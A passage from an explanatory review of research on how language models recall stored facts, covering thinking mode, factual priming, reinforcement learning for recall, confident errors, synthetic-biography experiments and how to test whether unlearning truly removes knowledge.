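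Extra computation explains only part of the improvement from the phrase. The model might also perform better in thinking mode for other reasons, such as having seen more examples of that mode in training. To check this, the researchers left thinking on but included the phrase only once. Repeating the phrase worked consistently better than including it once. Both versions use thinking mode and neither contains any information, so the difference is good evidence that length matters.

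More length did not always help. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that even a meaningless phrase can help because additional tokens let a model get around the limited number of layers in a single pass. Real thinking does this because the model chooses each token based on its previous computation, and that token then starts again at the first layer. A fixed phrase only adds positions where the layers can process the question in parallel, and the answer can draw on all of them through attention. It can't carry results back to the first layer. The experiment doesn't show what the model computes at the added positions.

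The Pennington question is the paper's example of this effect. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although the thinking text only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out. The model also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but gave a wrong answer with the single phrase. A one-year difference could easily be luck, so the averages are much better evidence than this case.

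### Related facts as a reminder

The other explanation is that a model recalls a fact more easily after generating related ones. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

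They tested this by extracting the facts from each piece of thinking and giving the model only those facts. They filtered the facts first, because including the answer would invalidate the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the complete factual statements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted those that only repeated the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then deleted every statement that linked the question to either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. For the Nepal question, this removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but kept those about the first nine.

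The filter allowed statements that mentioned the answer in a different context, so a list might still have contained Birendra's name, which the model could have picked out without recalling much. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer or a more general or specific form of it. The model performed worse, but still much better than it did with a control text of similar length that repeated "There is no factual information in the context."

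The filtered facts recovered most of the pass@k gain even with thinking off. When the researchers left thinking on but replaced the thinking text with these facts, the results on EntityQuestions matched those of full thinking with far fewer tokens. In the Nepal example, the facts led to Birendra and the control text to the seventh king.

This is good evidence that the content of the thinking matters, but the facts may not be independent of the answer. A model that has already reached the answer Birendra may then write about his family and his reign, and those details can point to him even after the filter has removed his name. Using only facts from thinking that ended in a wrong answer would be a harder test. If those facts still helped, they could not have come from a correct answer the model had already found.

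### False facts along the way

The facts a model generates to help itself recall an answer can be false and lead it to a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with a web search. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, though a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of 10%. They also told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some true but obscure facts may have counted as false.

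On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts in the model's thinking were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference could come from how hard the questions are, since a model that knows little about an obscure author, for example, will probably get both the related facts and the answer wrong.

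The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question. For each question with at least 10 samples containing false facts and at least 10 containing correct facts, they plotted the share of right answers in the first group against the share in the second. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers interpreted a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts reduce accuracy.

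But random error in the horizontal values flattens such a line even if false facts do no harm. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every question had only 10 samples with correct facts, the expected slope with no effect at all would be

$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/60} \approx 0.83$$

where 1/12 is the variance of the true shares and 1/60 is the average variance from sampling. With 50 samples per question, the slope would be about 0.96. Many questions probably had more than 10 samples, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the average difference within questions would have been easier to interpret. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical thinking would show directly whether they cause wrong answers.

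Keeping only samples whose thinking contained facts that were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains are slightly larger than the gain from selecting samples with a probe in the Inside-Out study. But the method needs a web search to check each fact, and anyone who can search the web could look up the answer directly.

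### Rewarding right answers

Developers usually use mathematics and programming problems to train models to think, but this may not teach the models to search their memory well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already think by default. Scores on factual questions rose by an average of 0.8 points. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 also improved, but the other three models got slightly worse.

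They then trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the reference exactly and 0.5 if it merely contained it, with a deduction of 0.1 for the wrong format. Nothing rewarded the thinking itself. The model answered each question eight times, and training adjusted the probability of each attempt according to its advantage, the difference between its reward $r_k$ and the average of the eight:

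$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

If one of eight attempts scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight score 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The table shows results in per cent before and after training. For extracted recall, another model extracts a span from the response, and the answer counts as right if a reference answer appears in that span.

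| Test set | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Extracted recall, before | Extracted recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 74.5 | – | – |

The large gains in exact match mostly reflect the model learning to write answers in the expected form. Extracted recall, the better measure of facts, rose 9.9 points on TriviaQA but much less on the datasets not used in training. The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful thinking helped less than reinforcement learning, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA.

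Ma and Hewitt leave open whether the trained model recalled more or guessed better, and they regard better reasoning and better-judged guesses as two ends of a spectrum. The model's thinking became slightly longer after training, from 94 to 107 tokens on average for TriviaQA, but they could not see a consistent improvement in its quality. In many cases the trained model gave the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, for example, the original model reasoned its way to the wrong answer, "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one named Rudyard Kipling immediately.

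### Training without any thinking

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer immediately, without thinking first. They excluded test questions that asked for facts in the training set. Accuracy rose by an average of 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 34.6% to 49.6%. None of the models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they rarely produced a correct answer for training to reward.

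Some of the measured gain may come from grading. In a check of 200 answers, the grading model agreed with human graders on 89% of answers given before training and 95% of those given afterwards. Every disagreement was a right answer that the grading model had marked wrong. If the sample was representative, about 6 points of the improvement could come from answers becoming easier to recognise as correct. With so few answers, that difference could also be chance, and it is smaller than the gains on Natural Questions, which were 13 to 16 points.

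To find out where the new right answers came from, Yang and colleagues took the questions from Natural Questions that each model had failed before training and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 earlier samples. Training corrected about 52% of the failures where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. The models probably produced some of these missing answers too rarely for them to appear in 128 samples.

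The trained models did as well with one or two samples as the original models did with 16 or 32, but the gap had narrowed considerably by 256 samples. So this training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. In the Gemini and Qwen experiments, by contrast, thinking kept its advantage up to 100 samples. The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, so they don't establish that thinking helps models recall facts that they couldn't recall through training.

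Moving an answer to the top isn't necessarily better recall either. The models improved on facts absent from their training questions, so they learned something general. They could have become better at retrieving facts, or better at predicting which kind of answer a question usually has. Yang and colleagues conclude that training unlocks stored knowledge, but they did not test how much the second possibility could contribute.

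### Why a known answer loses to a wrong one

A model can also fail on a fact that it normally recalls. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in base versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. Then they changed the text before the question and checked for wrong answers.

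Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Across all models and prompts, the models answered incorrectly on 4% to 24% of the facts they knew. Error rates were highest when the prompt contained several wrong answers to other questions, but instructions to be truthful also led to errors on 4% to 12% of known facts.

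The test for knowledge gave the model three worked examples, while the truthful instructions came with only one, so some errors could come from having fewer examples rather than from the wording. Repeating the original prompt with one example would show how many.

An added instruction to answer factually, regardless of any problems in the text, corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions that the model had failed in all six attempts. Simhi and colleagues attribute the errors on those questions to missing knowledge, but six failures are weak evidence for that. Their test would have classified the Volvo B58 as unknown to Gemma, and Yang and colleagues corrected the answers to some questions after 128 failures.

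The questions themselves don't seem to be the main source of the errors. When two models both knew a fact and at least one failed on a question about it, both failed only 10% to 36% of the time. If difficult wording were the main cause, different models should fail on more of the same questions.

Models make some of these errors with high certainty. *HACK* (2025), by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even with this threshold, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Instruction-tuned models made such errors too. In a comparison of two sizes of Gemma 2, the 27-billion-parameter model was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

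Some of these confident errors recur when the prompt changes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama's errors under two prompts about schoolwork, one from a child with a school project and one about two students taking a test. On TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Random errors would not favour the same questions under both prompts, so something about how the model handles those facts must make them vulnerable, though the shared school theme may account for part of the overlap.

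It is still unclear why a model that has stored the right answer gives a wrong one. A strong association could favour the wrong answer, as the BMW engine may do for the Volvo B58, but none of the three studies tests this. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also pushed hidden states in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA facts, so it can help a model give the right answer, but it doesn't show what caused the error. They call for more research into the causes.

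To look for the cause, one could run Llama on the Greenland question with both prompts and copy hidden states from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. The layer at which the answer changed from "Arctic fox" back to "polar bear" would show where the two runs differ in a way that affects the answer.

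## Can a wrong answer show that a fact was never learned or has been removed?

Simhi and colleagues knew that Llama had stored the fact that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, because it had given that answer six times out of six. For most wrong answers, nobody knows what the training text contained or how much of it the model kept. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts, so that they know exactly what a model was trained on.

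### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random. The employer determined a sixth fact, the city where the person worked. Each person had a six-sentence biography. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton, studied at MIT and worked at Meta.

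They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the rest. Fine-tuning taught the models what a question looks like, but the answers to the test questions had appeared only in the biographies.

A model trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Over half of the correct answers were birth dates, which immediately follow the name. The model got 33% of the birth dates right. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times still failed.

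| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, worded differently, in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded the same, in random orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently, in random orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They ran a biography through the model and tried to predict the employer from the hidden state at different points. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, hardly better than always naming the most common employer, until the word just before the employer, where it was right nearly 100% of the time. The model had apparently linked Meta to the combination of birthday, university and major rather than to the person's name. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, a probe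 could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

A low probe score doesn't show that a fact is absent either. The model could recite Forger's employer, so its parameters held the fact, but the hidden state at her name did not contain it. An encoding test like the one in WikiProfile supplies the preceding text, so it would have detected the fact.

Varied wording about some people can help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model on questions about this second group only. Accuracy on the first group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although those people still had a single biography each. General text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. Including questions about half of the people in the original training also raised accuracy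 on the other half, to 86.6% with one biography each. A model's ability to answer a question about a rare fact therefore depends partly on the content and form of its other training data.

These small models were trained on little except biographies. Ordinary training text describes many people in many ways and contains plenty of questions, so such near-total failure is probably uncommon in commercial models. The experiment still shows that a model can store a fact verbatim and get nearly every question about it wrong.

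### Larger models and less orderly text

Results with pretrained models are less clear. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers further trained a 70-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia-style documents. The model recalled only 62.7% of the facts, even with sophisticated rewording of the training text. It may never have stored the other 37.3%, or it may have stored them in a form that the questions did not elicit. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

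Methods other than rewording also help. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) taught biographies to pretrained models, and its training method did better with single documents than ordinary training did with paraphrases, for the same number of training steps. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) randomly corrupted the input text during training, so each passage produced many different inputs. This consistently beat ordinary further training on several datasets and model families. Both results would make sense if varied wording helps by preventing the model from relying on the exact words before a fact.

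Correct answers need checking too, even when the facts are invented. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on documents about fictional events, which improved the models' answers to questions. But some results suggested that the models were using general patterns in the fictional texts instead of the individual facts. If most of the invented festivals took place in autumn, for instance, a model could often guess the month of a festival it had never read about. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tries to prevent this with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options should look as plausible as the right one to a model that hasn't learned the fact. Its invented facts also appear in 200 to 300 short texts per subject and language, which is closer to how real facts are scattered over the web than five tidy biographies are.

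### Facts that developers tried to remove

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model, for example because it is private or comes from copyrighted text. Unlearning is training intended to remove such knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change a model's parameters assume that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows.

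Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter standard. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the parameters after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if the mutual information between the two is zero:

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost that year, its parameters should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so.

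Nobody can compute how much information about a set of facts remains in a real model's parameters, so researchers estimated it by retraining. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. The year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if accuracy returns on the facts left out of retraining, those facts must have remained in the parameters after unlearning.

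Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For event years and two other sets of facts from the original training, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. The questions had four options, so a model with no knowledge would get about 25% right, and the ratio does not correct for this. If the original model scored $a$, the recovered share of its margin over chance is

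$$\frac{0.88a - 0.25}{a - 0.25}$$

If $a$ is 0.8, the figure is 83%. The correction therefore makes little difference to the conclusion that these methods hid most of the facts and removed few.

Deeb and Roger also used fine-tuning to teach the model randomly generated birthdays, then tried to remove them. With two of the three removal methods, the recovery ratio was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2%, so if the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, complete removal would give a ratio of about 32%. In this case, the wrong answers may well have meant that the facts were gone. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind.

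The researchers also checked the test on a model known to contain the facts. They taught birthdays to the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. But a failed recovery still doesn't prove that a fact was removed, because a model could hide each fact in a different place, and then retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

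### Comparing with a model that never had the facts

Invented facts allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can train the same model with and without them. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) did this with TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. They trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on data that included certain fictitious authors and 30 on data that left them out, then tested how well 20 measures could tell the two groups apart.

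Overlap between the models' written answers and the correct ones had an AUC of only 0.722, while the Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, reached 0.947. The overlap result was based on each model's answers to a whole set of questions, so a single wrong answer is even weaker evidence.

Lee and colleagues' own measure reached 0.971. They run a question and its correct answer through a model that knows the facts, replace its hidden states at one layer with those from the unlearned model, and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They then do the same with hidden states from a model that never learned the facts. If the two drops at layer $l$ are $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$, the score is

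$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}} \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{never}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}}}$$

where "clip" limits the ratio to values from 0 to 1, and the sums include only layers where the second drop is above a small threshold. A score of 1 means that the hidden states are no more useful than those of a model that never had the fact, and 0 means that they are fully intact. In one example the correct answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the hidden states of the model without the fact lowered its log-probability by 1.299, and those of the unlearned model by only 0.299, which gives a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the fact was still there.

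One method trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the authors. A model trained this way scored 0.076 on average, so the facts were almost untouched despite its refusals. On yes-no questions it scored 0.624, perhaps because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes". A score of 0.77 best separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them. When Lee and colleagues chose one model for each of eight unlearning methods, two scored above 0.77. Unlearning can therefore work, at least on facts that a small model learned by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger's results suggest are easier to remove.

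In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) also used TOFU and compared single answers with 64 random samples. The scores in the table measure how often the answers imply the correct one.

| Model | Single answer | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 |
| After NPO, which penalises the unwanted answers | 18.6 | 75.9 |
| After RMU, which disturbs the hidden states | 17.4 | 96.7 |
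| After PARS, their own method | 13.0 | 73.7 |

After every method, repeated sampling brought up far more correct answers than a single attempt did. But RMU can't have taught the model anything new about the authors, and its score over 64 samples is higher than the original model's. More varied guesses would produce this, since some would match by accident. Without a model that never saw the authors, nobody can say how much of the 73.7 to 96.7 is leftover knowledge. (The paper's introduction also credits PARS with perfect forgetting and a reduction of 82.7% over 64 samples, but these results show a reduction of about 13%.)

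The same problem affects their probes, which were trained to produce answers from each layer's hidden states. For almost all the methods, the probes recovered more than the models stated. In a separate test on news articles, three unlearned models were asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John. They answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while probes on an earlier layer all gave the correct year, 2005. The three matching answers suggest that the models still held the fact, but a probe for a model never trained on the article might sometimes produce the correct year by chance.

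Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) collected questions that might reveal such damage in one unlearned model. The model's answers received very low marks on 39 of 100 questions close to the removed topic and on 538 of 600 less obviously related questions. Because the questions were chosen to find damage, these rates don't apply to questions in general, but they do show that a wrong answer after unlearning can be a side effect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore tests neighbouring topics separately from the removed ones and from unrelated material.

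The opposite error is also possible. An earlier paper, also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), found that a model can infer a fact that seems to be gone from related knowledge it still has. For instance, a model that had lost the city where Forger works could still deduce it from the location of her employer's headquarters.

### What one result can show

| Result | What it supports | How it can mislead |
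|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | The model can produce the fact when asked in this way | The model may have guessed, or inferred the answer from other facts |
| A wrong answer | The model did not produce the fact in this attempt | Another wording, more context or thinking may bring it out |
| No correct answer in many samples | The answer is very improbable after this prompt | Sampling settings can exclude it, and a probe may still rank it first, as with "Volvo Buses" |
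| Success with the source context | The parameters hold the fact in a form that the original text can trigger | The text may contain enough clues for a guess, and the model may fail every ordinary question |
| A high probe score | The hidden states contain something that favours this answer | The probe may respond to a familiar name or the model's own opinion, and the model may not use the information |

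How strongly a wrong answer suggests that a fact is missing also depends on the model. If a model always fails on facts it has not stored, then

$$P(\text{missing} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(\text{missing})}{P(\text{missing}) + P(\text{stored and failed})}$$

GPT-5 had not encoded 4.7% of the facts in WikiProfile, and without thinking it failed to recall another 33.7% that it had encoded. So only about 12% of its failures were on facts it had not encoded. For Gemma 3 1B, the share was 86%. Counting only the two direct questions raises GPT-5's share to just 22%. GPT-5 has probably failed to store a larger share of facts about the record labels of obscure musicians, so a wrong answer there would be better evidence that the fact is missing.

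### What an audit can cover

Researchers can't examine many facts this closely. Inside-Out needed about 1.7 million sampled answers per model to cover roughly 1,700 questions about four relations. WikiProfile is much cheaper to run on a large model, at about 23 cents per fact.

At that price, testing all 697,572 facts in the version of DBpedia used in one recent study would cost about $160,000 per model. A model can hold far more facts than that. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a model with 7 billion parameters. A fact whose answer is one of a thousand possibilities takes about 10 bits, so a model of that size could store about 1.4 billion of them. The 1,700 questions in Inside-Out would cover fewer than one in 800,000. Real models may store much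 less than their capacity, but no realistic list of questions would come close to covering what they store.

Sampling can solve part of this problem. Suppose a developer tries to remove 100,000 facts and tests a random 3,000 of them. If the model fails on all $n$ tested facts, then with 95% confidence the share it could still answer is at most about

$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{3{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

which still leaves room for about 100 facts. This limit applies only to facts on the developer's list and to the kind of question in the test. It can't rule out that the model knows something that nobody thought to include, and it gives no assurance to a particular person whose birthday was not among the 3,000.

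In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer an estimate that requires fewer queries to the large model. They ask the model about a sample of facts, then train a linear layer to predict the results from embeddings, which are vectors that a separate, smaller model computes from the text of each fact. For the remaining facts, they need only the embeddings.

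The table compares the best embedding for each model with a rule that always predicts the more common result.

| Model | DBpedia, best embedding | DBpedia, fixed rule | YAGO, best embedding | YAGO, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 69.5% | 60.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 67.2% | 71.1% | 68.0% |

The method worked well for the two GPT-4o models on DBpedia, but on YAGO, another database of general facts, it was only slightly better than the fixed rule for Llama. It failed completely for Llama 3.3 70B, whose own responses were close to random. The samples contained only about 0.1% of each database, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

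The method also predicts only a weak sign of knowledge. It counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly when asked whether a true statement is true or false, and guessing would succeed half the time. The models passed for about 40% to 70% of the facts, so many passes could be guesses. Sharma and colleagues did not try open-ended or multiple-choice questions.

The embeddings could still help an auditor decide where to look. If they predict that a model knows few facts about record labels, the auditor can spend more of the budget on those facts. They help little in checking whether unlearning has removed a particular fact, because the embedding of a sentence about Forger's employer is the same before and after unlearning. Even if the auditor retrained the linear layer on the unlearned model's responses, the layer would probably still predict that the model knows her employer, as long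 as the model knew the employers of similar people.
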